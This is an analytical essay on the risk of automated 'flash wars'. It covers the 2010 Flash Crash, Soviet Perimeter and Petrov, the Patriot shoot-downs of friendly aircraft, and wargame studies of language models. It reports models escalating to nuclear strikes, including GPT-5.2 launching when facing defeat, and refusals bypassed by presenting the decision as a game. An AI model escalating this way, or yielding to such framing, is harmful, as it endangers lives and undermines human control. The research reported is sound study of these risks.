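*The Machine Beneath* (Price, Walker and Wiley, 2018) imagines a flash war in which people approve every lethal step. The story, written by three US officers, is set in the South China Sea on 17 May 2024. The United States and China each have an AI system that looks for signs of attack and recommends responses. At 4:35 a.m. a Vietnamese fishing vessel collides with a Chinese ship carrying secret weapons, and the ship sinks. China has let its system start some non-lethal preparations by itself, including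 logistics, cyber operations and satellite manoeuvres. At 4:47 the American system reports that these preparations are under way.

American leaders order a show of force at 5:15. The Chinese system classifies it as preparation for an attack and recommends striking first, and Chinese leaders agree at 5:20. Seven seconds later, the American system warns that missiles will reach the Philippines in 73 seconds and recommends a limited nuclear strike. By 6:24, millions of people are dead. Both governments then retire their systems, but almost every country eventually fields a similar one.

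The story is fiction and gives no evidence of how likely such a war is. It does show a weakness in the usual safeguard, a rule requiring human approval for every shot. The only automated actions were non-lethal, so the rule would have changed nothing. But speed matters less to the plot than it seems. Forty-five minutes pass between the collision and the Chinese decision, which is long enough for a telephone call. Price and colleagues think the war would probably not have happened if the systems had recommended one. The leaders fail mainly because they trust advice they can't examine.

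### Thirty-six minutes on 6 May 2010

The crash that inspired the comparison is much better documented. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the account that two US regulators published after their joint inquiry, which drew partly on an early version of the paper's own research.

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, in a nervous market with fewer buyers than usual, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-minis track the S&P 500 index of large US companies, and the fund company was selling them to protect itself against a fall in shares it already owned. The program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how quickly the contracts sold. This is reasonable when high volume means that many people want to buy. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts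 back and forth, and then the program sells faster even though no new buyers have arrived.

High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell in fractions of a second, were among the first to buy the contracts. Other traders bought E-minis and sold the matching shares or index funds, which spread the selling pressure from the futures market to the stock market. By 2:45 the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 the remaining offers to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 per cent of the number at the start of the day.

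At that moment the exchange's computers stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. The safeguard, called Stop Logic, pauses trading when a chain of stop orders would move the E-mini by more than six index points. Stop orders sell automatically once the price drops to a set level, so one sale can trigger another. During the pause, traders can still enter, change or cancel orders, but no trades go through until an auction sets a new starting price. Trading resumed at 2:45:33, and prices steadied and soon began to rise.

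Many individual shares and funds kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, traders completed more than 20,000 transactions in over 300 securities at prices at least 60 per cent away from their 2:40 prices. By 3:08 the E-mini was almost back to its level before the drop, and most other securities had recovered too.

An automatic brake stopped E-mini trading at machine speed, without a decision by any official. It covered the whole market because all E-mini trading takes place on one exchange. Shares trade in many places, and no comparable brake covered them all. According to *New Stock-by-Stock Circuit Breakers*, a bulletin from the SEC, the US securities regulator, some exchanges halted or slowed trading in a stock while others carried on, sometimes at drastically lower prices. The fall wasn't broad enough to trigger the existing market-wide halts. The contrast fits the view that a pause works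 best if everyone has to observe it, though this isn't a controlled comparison.

The cause is still disputed. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, replied to the inquiry that the fund company's 75,000 contracts made up only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-mini volume. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the market, and a senior regulator called his conduct "at least significantly responsible" for the imbalance of orders. Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual trading pattern as prices fell. But these traders and the other intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts between them, so their usual trading could not come close to absorbing a sale of 75,000.

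In May 2012, the SEC extended the existing safeguards by approving a plan to prevent trades in a stock during rapid price swings, along with revised halts for the whole market (Nazareth, Citera and colleagues, 2012, *"Limit Up-Limit Down" Plan and Circuit Breakers Approved*). These measures limit the damage from flash crashes but do not prevent them. Small flash crashes continued, and on one day in August 2015 exchanges triggered more than 1,000 circuit breakers.

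### Two Soviet warnings

Soviet leaders feared that an American first strike would kill them before they could order retaliation, so they built Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) describes how the system monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear attack. If it detected one and could not establish a link with the leadership, it automatically delegated launch authority to the lower-level official who operated it.

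Perimeter, the Soviet nuclear retaliation system, automated the transfer of launch authority but left the launch itself to a person. That person could have refused but, with the leadership out of contact, would have had few ways to check what had happened. The Soviet Union never faced this situation, so it is unknown what the operators would have done.

The system may have made a hasty launch less tempting. A leader who knows that retaliation will follow his death can wait when a warning looks doubtful, while one without that assurance may think he has to fire before the missiles land. Automating one step in the chain could therefore have given people more time at another. The danger was that a false detection might coincide with a broken communications link, leaving someone in a bunker to decide whether to launch when no attack had taken place.

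On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's automated warning system falsely reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. Only the detection was automatic. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to report the attack to headquarters, where his superiors would have had minutes to decide whether to retaliate. Petrov thought that nobody would begin a nuclear war with only five missiles and that the new computer system was probably wrong, so he reported a malfunction. Soviet satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off clouds for missile launches.

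Introducing her interview with Scharre, Rodriguez presents retaliation as almost certain if Petrov had followed protocol. Scharre was more cautious in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), writing that it was unclear how headquarters would have treated the warning. His caution seems right, since Petrov's superiors could also have reasoned that five missiles were too few for a real first strike. But they were frightened, and some Soviet leaders suspected that a NATO exercise due soon afterwards was cover for a surprise attack. The hotline to Washington would have been of little help, because the American government would have denied an attack even if it had launched one.

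Scharre asks what an autonomous system would have done in Petrov's place and answers, "Whatever it was programmed to do." The point is fair, but Petrov also departed from his instructions. Another human in the loop might have looked at the same screen and passed the warning on, as doctrine required.

In his interview with Rodriguez, Scharre describes another Soviet system of the 1980s, VRYAN, which was meant to estimate the likelihood of a surprise American attack. It drew on indicators such as stocks in blood banks and the whereabouts of senior leaders. KGB officers had an incentive to file reports whether or not they had learned anything, so much of the data was worthless. Even with good data, nobody could have checked the estimates properly, because there was no record of surprise nuclear attacks to test them against. The failure had nothing to do with speed, since Soviet leaders with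 weeks to think could still have been misled by an estimate whose origins they didn't know.

### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

The US Army's Patriot missile system defends against incoming aircraft and missiles, a job in which seconds matter. It tracks and identifies these targets automatically, and its crew can either require human approval for each shot or let it fire by itself. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft.

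On 24 March a battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The electronic system that should have identified the aircraft as friendly also failed. The battery needed human approval to fire, the one safeguard meant to catch such errors, but the operator gave it and the Tornado's crew died. An army investigation later criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question", an example of the automation bias that psychologists have measured in experiments.

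A day later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the battery and destroyed the radar, but nobody died. Of these cases, this one most resembles a small flash war, because a machine's action looked like an attack and the pilot responded with a real one. It went no further, perhaps largely because the pilot and the battery's crew belonged to the same armed forces and shared commanders who could sort it out.

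After the Tornado's loss, the army kept its Patriots on standby so that they would not fire automatically. On 2 April one battery registered an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of electromagnetic interference, which may have come from other American radars. The operator switched the battery from standby to ready to prepare for an engagement. But the battery was still set to fire automatically, so the switch caused it to fire. Its missile hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot. Investigators never established why it had homed in on that aircraft.

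The second shoot-down shows the danger of returning a function to human control only partway. Standby was supposed to give control back to people, but it left the automatic setting on, and the operator either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure. Even so, the army could accept the risk of holding its batteries back during an invasion. Patriots engaged only eleven targets in the whole campaign, two of them friendly aircraft. Holding the batteries back would have been far more dangerous against an enemy firing hundreds of missiles.

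Scharre argues that the crews, despite their mistakes, prevented something worse because they could see that a battery had gone wrong and stop it, whereas a fully autonomous version might have kept firing at friendly aircraft until it ran out of missiles. He adds that people tend to make different mistakes, while identical machines can all fail in the same way. The Patriot record supports this second claim less well than the first, because if crews throughout the force had learned to trust the system without question, many of them could have made the same mistake as the first operator.

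*Machine Failing* (2024) argues instead that such accidents begin years earlier, in how armed forces buy systems and develop their software. Its cases include the Patriot shoot-downs and the 2017 collision of the destroyer USS John McCain, which killed ten sailors. The US Navy's review of that collision found that designers tended to add automation without considering its effect on crews trained on older equipment. Consistent with this explanation, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in the Tornado case that the identification system had performed badly in many training exercises and wondered why nobody had fixed it. If such accidents do begin in procurement and software development, giving operators a few more seconds would help less than giving them a better console and a working identification system.

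### Where the comparison with markets fails

An exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, but Scharre points out that in war "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'". Brown, Gould and Hamilton raise the same problem in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*. They still favour circuit breakers for military AI. These would need an agreement between rivals, because if one country paused only its own machines, the enemy might use the pause to attack.

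Mistakes in a market are also easier to undo than mistakes in war. After the 2010 crash, US exchanges cancelled trades made at prices 60 per cent or more away from their pre-crash level. No authority can undo a missile strike, and the deaths it causes give the other side a reason to continue fighting even after both governments realise the first shot was an error.

Trading programs interact constantly. Firms lose money when their programs behave badly, regulators collect the records, and both can learn from these failures. Opposing military systems might first interact in a crisis, and because each side would have kept its software secret, their designers would have had little chance to discover a dangerous combination of rules beforehand. However, systems that rarely interact have few opportunities to trigger each other.

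These differences mostly make war look more dangerous than trading, but physical limits on fighting reduce the danger. An order to sell arrives almost at once, while aircraft take hours to cross an ocean and armies take weeks to assemble. Forces also run out of ammunition. A general who distrusts a machine's recommendation to attack can often wait until morning, whereas a trader who waits that long has missed the trade. Waiting is hardest for people under missile attack and for a government that expects to lose its weapons unless it uses them first.

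The automatic weapons that armed forces have used longest are also unlikely to start a spiral. Price and colleagues describe a rapid-firing gun on US warships that shoots at approaching aircraft and missiles, and a land-based system that shoots down rockets and shells. Two such systems on opposite sides of a border would never set each other off, because each fires only at incoming objects. A spiral requires automated actions that the other side's machines treat as threats, such as raising an alert, locking on a radar or breaking into a network. Cyber operations are the most plausible setting, since software needs no fuel or transport and already acts at machine speed. The most likely first stage of a flash war may therefore involve no weapons, as in the South China Sea story.

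### Automation that states left switched off

States have also chosen not to automate. Scharre told Rodriguez that countries have had automated air and missile defences since at least the 1980s, but have not used the automatic modes widely in combat. Captains switch them on when they expect an attack too fast for people to handle. *AI and Autonomy in War*, a 2018 report from the US defence research organisation CNA, argued that common fears about military autonomy either assumed more capable technology than existed or ignored that armed forces use weapons as one part of a larger process that involves people throughout. Advances in AI have since made much of the first point out of date, but the second still applies wherever that process still involves people throughout.

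The United States also declined to copy Perimeter, even though its main rival had built it. When Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that America needs a dead hand of its own, they took for granted that it had none. The country had less need for one because its submarines could retaliate after a first strike. Schwartz and Horowitz think that secure retaliatory forces reduce the temptation to automate, and that leaders are often reluctant to give up personal control over crucial decisions. This case counts against the claim that a rival's delegation forces a state to follow, because the United States faced the same fear as the Soviet Union and had another way to meet it.

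Restraint can also end once a system has proved profitable. Price and colleagues describe how the Man Group, an investment firm, at first quarantined an AI trading system because its engineers couldn't explain the trades it made. After test runs produced steady profits, the firm put the technology to use and came to use AI in managing more than $12 billion, although nobody could yet explain all the AI's decisions. An army has no equivalent of those test runs in peacetime, so its caution might last longer than an investment firm's. Scharre expects the decisive evidence to come from the battlefield, where a government that is losing would find it hard to insist on an explanation.

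### How often machines might start a fight

Writers chose these cases because something went wrong, or nearly did. They rarely write about the times when a warning system worked or an operator correctly rejected a bad recommendation, so the cases show that certain failures can happen but not how often they do.

Even for the Patriot, which has unusually good figures, the rate of friendly fire differs greatly depending on whether it is measured per engagement or per sortie. Two of the eleven engagements (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft, a rate that army investigators called unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, so the Patriots shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,000 sorties. The Defense Science Board reasoned that the campaign's sixty Patriot batteries might have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare fault could cause a death.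 Scharre connects this with the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that in a complicated system whose parts affect one another quickly, disastrous combinations of small faults are rare on any given day but almost certain over a long enough period.

The absence of any recorded flash war is only mildly reassuring. If there had been twenty crises, each with a 14 per cent risk that opposing automated systems would set off a flash war, all twenty would still have passed without one about 5 per cent of the time. The real number of such crises is unknown and may be much smaller, because few rivals have yet faced each other with systems that can respond to one another without human involvement.

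Perimeter and the Patriot systems used in 2003 followed rules written by engineers, and investigators could later work out much of what had gone wrong. A modern AI system might be far better at telling a Tornado jet from a missile, but harder to predict when it interacts with a similar system.

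## Simulated crises with AI systems making the decisions

There is almost no record of modern AI systems facing each other in a real crisis, so researchers have simulated such crises. Most recent experiments use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, which learn to produce text from vast amounts of human writing. In these experiments, a government has already handed its decisions to AI, so the results are little help in predicting whether any government would do so. The experiments are more useful for testing whether AI systems escalate more than people do, whether the danger comes from one system's habits or from how two systems react to each other, and whether a deadline increases the danger.

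### From human players to language models

Wargames are exercises in which players make decisions for the sides in an imaginary conflict. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) used one at RAND, a US research organisation, to study how AI might affect deterrence. It recommended that planners play out more scenarios and test how much new systems, and new ways of using them, could escalate a conflict. For *Algorithmic Stability*, CSIS, a Washington think tank, ran crisis games in early 2023 for people with at least ten years of national security experience. CSIS randomly varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI, but people still made the decisions.

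*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes simulations in which language models made decisions for countries. In each simulation, a single model played all eight countries, which resembled simplified real states. On each of 14 simulated days, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. A separate model then described the consequences. The team tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, from three starting points: a calm world, an invasion and a cyberattack.

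All five models escalated, often suddenly, and most did so even when the scenario began calmly. The simulated countries tended to enter arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones.

The scoring gave rare disasters a lot of weight. Elbaum and Panter (2025), who later repeated part of the experiment, report in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* that a step towards peace scored as low as −2 and a nuclear strike scored 60, so it took at least thirty peace initiatives to offset one strike. That may be a sensible way to value a nuclear war, but a few unusual runs can dominate an average.

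The same model played every country, so the experiment could not show whether a calmer rival would have prevented the escalation. The results do suggest that training matters. GPT-4-Base, which escalated most, was the only model trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers reward a model for answers that people prefer.

Rivera and colleagues had no human players to compare with the models. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared the two in *Human vs. Machine* (2024), using a crisis between the United States and China with no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than national security experts, and their choices shifted when the scenario changed, according to a summary of the results in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). This is the most direct evidence that models escalate more than people, but it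 shows only that they do so in some cases.

### Twenty-one nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports the best-known recent experiment, a tournament at King's College London between OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The models led two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

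On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose what it would actually do. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions described in words. Payne gave each action a value that the models could not see: 0 for returning all forces to their pre-crisis positions, 450 for a limited nuclear strike, 850 for a threat to destroy cities and 1,000 for all-out nuclear war. The side that chose the higher value gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points won the game outright.

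Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. The models' options included eight ways to concede something, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but no model ever chose one. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 moves that involved nuclear weapons in some way.

The 95 per cent figure is the share of games in which at least one move reached 450 or more. That range includes threats to destroy cities, which don't involve setting off a weapon. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique posted on an online forum, calculates from Payne's data that even the most aggressive model went that high in at most 11 per cent of its moves.

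Three games ended in all-out nuclear war, but a model deliberately chose it in only one. Gemini did so on the fourth turn of a crisis in which each side had been told to expect a first strike. The other two resulted from a rule meant to imitate the confusion of war. Whenever a model made a nuclear-level move, the game had a 5 to 15 per cent chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one game and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other, and the rule turned both into attacks on cities.

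The forum critique counts 46 such accidents across the tournament and objects that they could only make a crisis worse. In a real crisis, a garbled order might also stop an attack. The two wars ended their games immediately, so GPT-5.2 had no chance to explain that it had started them by accident.

The scoring favoured escalation too. A model gained ground by choosing a more severe action than its rival, and had no separate way to win by reaching a settlement. In one crisis, Payne's instructions warned the models that backing down would cause allies to defect. Nuclear war counted as mutual destruction only if both sides launched all-out attacks on the same turn. A model that never made concessions was therefore partly responding to these incentives.

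The three models behaved differently under the same rules, so the rules can't fully explain their behavior. Claude often threatened to destroy cities but never launched an all-out attack. Gemini was erratic, and its actions matched its announcements only half the time. GPT-5.2 was restrained in some games and extremely aggressive in others, depending largely on whether the game had a deadline.

### What a deadline changed

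Nine of Payne's games were open-ended and could run for up to 40 turns, and the other twelve had a deadline between turn 12 and turn 20. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with deadlines. Its typical peak escalation level was 175, the value for moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, in open-ended games and 900 in games with deadlines. It reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 17 per cent of open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

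On the last turn of a contest over mineral deposits, GPT-5.2 reasoned that it was behind, would lose everything and had no later turn in which to recover. It launched a limited nuclear strike and won. Payne suggests that training had made the model reluctant to escalate but had not ruled escalation out, and that the certainty of defeat overcame this reluctance.

The other two models hardly changed. Claude's average move rose from 187 to 198 on the scale, and Gemini's fell from 183 to 180. Even for GPT-5.2, the deadline may not have been the cause, because Payne used different crises for the two sets of games. In one deadline crisis, the models were told that whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, they were told of a plot to overthrow their government and advised that "all options must be considered". Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines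 from that of these stories. He mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in earlier rounds of the first-strike crisis when the deadline was not enforced. That would be a fairer comparison, but he doesn't report how many such games there were.

A deadline in this tournament took away the models' chance to make up for a bad result later. They could still reason for as long on the last turn as on the first, unlike an officer with forty seconds to stop a missile. The tournament is therefore evidence about how a model behaves when it is about to lose for good, but it doesn't test what happens in a flash war, when people run out of time to intervene.

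### One system's habits or two systems' reactions

Payne ran the same crisis, which tested whether a state would stand by its allies, with several pairs of models. The game between Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities and ended after 16 turns. The game between GPT-5.2 and Claude went as far as a nuclear attack on a military base and ended after 19 turns. When GPT-5.2 played itself, the game lasted all 40 turns and neither side went beyond announcing that it was considering nuclear weapons. The result depended on which models were playing, and a restrained model stayed restrained when its opponent did too. But with so few games, luck could account for some of the difference.

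Jensen and colleagues tested models without an opponent to isolate the models' own tendencies. The researchers work at CSIS and at Scale AI, a company that develops military decision systems for the US government. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 situations written by experts. By changing which country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the stakes, they produced 9,514 questions. They asked each model each question five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

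In the 76 situations about escalation, models could choose to do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. The share of nuclear answers ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats, and actual nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's answers. A model can therefore choose nuclear threats even without a rival provoking it turn by turn.

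These leanings were unstable. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same escalation question five times, changing only the order of the options, all five answers agreed just 43 per cent of the time. For 24 per cent of the questions, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An adviser who asked once would get a confident answer, with no sign that asking again might reverse it. Gemini was the most consistent model and chose to do nothing most often, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

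The models' choices depended more on which country they were advising than on added warnings. They chose nuclear options in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in military doctrine rather than bias. The warnings, which described a threat to the state's survival and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike, significantly increased the rate for three of the eight models, by between 4 and 8 percentage points.

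*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models against an opponent whose moves were fixed. The models advised a fictional nuclear power in the last round of a contest with a country that had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Launching always guaranteed victory. The instructions stressed winning and never mentioned civilians or ethics. Touchent varied how badly the model's side needed to launch, wrote the instructions in four languages, and ran each combination 30 times.

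Five models launched nuclear weapons in most runs in every language. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more sensitive to the wording. When its side was already winning and had no need to launch, it launched in 40 per cent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. With the instructions still in English, the rate rose from 40 to 93 per cent when Touchent told the model to write out its analysis in English, but was 37 per cent when it was told to reason in Japanese. Touchent suspects that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, which has many words for the bomb's victims, draws the model towards moral arguments, but could not inspect the training data to check.

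GPT-5.2 was tested in all three experiments, so the set-ups can be compared. It was the most cautious model in Payne's open-ended games, and it almost never recommended nuclear use when Jensen and colleagues asked it single questions. But in Touchent's contest it launched in at least 93 per cent of runs in every scenario and language. A ranking of models from peaceful to dangerous would therefore depend heavily on the experiment used.

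Payne had reported very little escalation about six months earlier. In *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk* (2025), models escalated only once in more than 700 decisions about international disputes. In a civilian scenario about a championship, they took the equivalent gamble 85.6 per cent of the time when the question was framed around losses. Payne suggested that words such as "crisis" and "diplomacy" prompted the models to act like responsible statesmen. His tournament used plenty of similar language but gave the opposite impression, perhaps because it gave the models a rival, a history of broken promises and a reason to retaliate.

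Framing also has large effects in bigger games. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances*, Adl and Williams (2026) had eight models play the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada in a dispute over Greenland. Across 3,604 games, every model escalated more when the instructions presented American coercion as a real possibility, even though the players were also reacting to one another. In the English-language games, emphasising international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back almost to its normal level.

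### Comparing machines with people

Payne calls the rate of nuclear use in his tournament remarkably high by historical standards, since no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But leaders in a real crisis, unlike players in a game, could die if they choose badly. A fairer test would put people through the same 21 games, with the same scoring and accidents. Payne did not do this, and Jensen and colleagues also had no human answers for comparison.

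Some older evidence suggests that wargames become more violent when people are taken out of them. Rivera and colleagues cite research from 2021 which found that wargames with heavy computer automation were more likely to end in nuclear use. One proposed explanation was that the programs gave too little weight to the moral consequences of war. Those programs worked very differently from language models, so the finding may not carry over.

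Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, think it is a mistake to treat such experiments as wargames. They say the purpose of a wargame is to learn how people make decisions under pressure, which is why organisers question the players afterwards, whereas a game between language models provides information about language models. They also see little reason to be surprised by the escalation, because much of the published writing on nuclear strategy is about threats and resolve, and relatively little is about how to accept defeat or stop a war. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons in public, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts in private meetings that no model has read about.

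This is a strong objection to using models as substitutes for human players. It matters less for judging the dangers of delegation, because a government that let a model run a crisis would face the consequences of the model's behaviour, whatever its cause. If Panda and Reddie are right about the training texts, a model might take a rival's public threats literally when an experienced diplomat would recognise a bluff.

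Games with human players have also shown that machines can make a crisis milder. In *Wargame of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg (2022) gave groups of national security professionals almost identical crises in which either a crewed aircraft or a drone had been shot down. The groups that lost a drone escalated less, and Lin-Greenberg checked this result with a survey experiment. He later explained, in MIT's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*, that a state is less likely to retaliate when the aircraft it loses has nobody on board.

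This counts against the idea that replacing people with machines always makes war more likely to spread. It doesn't settle whether the total danger falls, because Lin-Greenberg also argues that states use force more often when they have drones. If drones doubled the number of incidents and halved the chance that each would escalate, the expected number of escalations would stay the same. In his games, people flew the aircraft remotely, and people decided how to respond to the loss. An automated command would show the same restraint only if it treated a lost drone differently from a lost crew.

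### Whether the models take the game seriously

Language models can write convincing fiction, so a model that launches a nuclear strike in an experiment may only be continuing a story. Rivera and colleagues tried to reduce this problem by telling the models that their actions would have real consequences and not mentioning a simulation. Touchent instead presented the decision as a move in an academic game, because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch. With the game framing, all of them played.

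The launch rates are hard to apply to a real crisis because a model that launches in a board game might refuse a genuine order. But that refusal would be a weak safeguard if an officer could get around it by telling the model that the war was a game. Armed forces already routinely plan real operations through games and exercises.

The results also date quickly. GPT-4 and Claude 2 are several generations old, and companies have already released newer models than those in the 2026 experiments. Findings about which model is most aggressive will probably soon be out of date. The sensitivity to wording has lasted better, since researchers found it in the 2024 models and again in the 2026 models.

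No state is known to have let a chatbot make the decisions in a nuclear crisis. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," Payne told Axios for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026). He added that models already advise human strategists and will probably do so more. Jensen and colleagues warn that the instructions, documents and tools an army would give its system could change how the system behaves, and they recommend testing the complete system that officials will use.

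### Making a model less aggressive

Elbaum and Panter tested whether changes to a model's instructions or settings could also make it less aggressive. They repeated the calm-start version of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training, and ran ten simulations for each change. An instruction of fewer than 50 words, which told the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting, cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by 48 per cent. The model used nuclear weapons about six times in the ten ordinary simulations and never in those with the de-escalation instruction.

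Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result does show that some of the alarming behaviour comes from careless set-up and is easy to reduce. But the result is from one small model, and the countries still escalated over the 14 days, although they did so less. The score also didn't measure whether a country achieved any of its own goals.

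The larger difficulty is that all eight countries received the same calming instruction. A real government could add one to its own system but would struggle to find out whether its rival had done the same. In Payne's open-ended games, the restrained GPT-5.2 lost to every other model it faced, and Claude learned to exploit its caution. Payne's scoring rewarded escalation, so these losses are poor evidence that restraint loses real crises. But a general staff that chose its systems by playing them against each other under similar rules would see the cautious version lose, and might well remove the fifty-word instruction.

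## Experiments on people who oversee machine advice

An aggressive model can do little harm if the officer reading its advice rejects it. Governments often respond to worries about AI advice by promising that a person will make the final decision. How well this safeguard works depends on how often that person notices a bad recommendation. Researchers have tested this on members of the public, cadets, serving soldiers and doctors.

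People who oversee machine advice can fail through automation bias, which includes missing a problem because the machine raised no alarm, or through algorithm aversion, which means rejecting advice that deserves trust. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) gives the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988. According to the paper, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, substituted their own judgement.

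### Forty-five seconds for each decision

A hypothetical officer who receives 80 recommendations an hour and takes no breaks has 45 seconds to review each one. If 5 per cent are wrong, that is four an hour, or 32 in an eight-hour shift.

| Share of wrong recommendations the officer catches | Wrong ones approved per hour | Wrong ones approved per shift |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.8 | 22.4 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 12.8 |
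| 90% | 0.4 | 3.2 |

Even an excellent reviewer approves about three mistakes a shift. That may be tolerable if the system plans fuel deliveries, but not if it picks buildings to bomb. If a proper check takes three minutes, the officer can check only 20 of the 80 recommendations that arrive each hour. The command then has to find three more officers, slow down, or approve the other 60 unchecked. An overly cautious officer who rejects a tenth of the good recommendations loses 7.6 of them an hour, and in air defence each rejection could let a missile through.

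The number of recommendations matters as much as how carefully each one is reviewed. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, imagines a traditional process that finds 100 legitimate targets a year and an AI system that produces 50 a day. If 5 per cent of the targets were wrong in both cases, the traditional process would produce five wrong targets a year without any review. The AI system would produce more than 900, and a reviewer who caught 90 per cent of them would still approve about 91.

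### Identifying aircraft with a machine's help

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, ran the largest experiment on this kind of decision, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft with some features hidden and had seven or ten seconds to say whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received a suggestion from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. The suggestions were right or wrong at random.

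People who knew least about AI changed their answers 20 per cent of the time after receiving AI advice. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People also changed their answers more often when the pictures were harder or when they had done badly when practising.

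Changing an answer wasn't necessarily a mistake, however. The average participant got only 53 per cent of the practice pictures right, barely better than guessing, so it was reasonable to take advice. The switching rates therefore show how much the advice influenced people, but not how much harm it did.

Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring harm. They gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and to 702 members of the public of similar age and education. On the easier pictures, which participants could check against a guide, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of trials and the public in 9.0 per cent. In trials where the AI was wrong, the predicted rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answers when the source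 of the advice had been extensively tested, which made almost no difference to the public.

Military training may explain the gap, but the experiment can't prove it because the cadets were volunteers and took part in 2025, three years after the public did.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make aversion far more common than automation bias. This figure is doubtful because, judging by the number of trials, it seems to cover every easy round with AI advice, including rounds where the advice matched the participant's first answer. A participant who was right from the start and kept that answer would then count as having rejected correct advice. Kahn and colleagues accept that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

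### Soldiers who distrust the machine

The best evidence that soldiers underuse AI comes from Israel. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a close replica of an AI system that armed forces use in targeting. They tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if many civilians might die. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no sign of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

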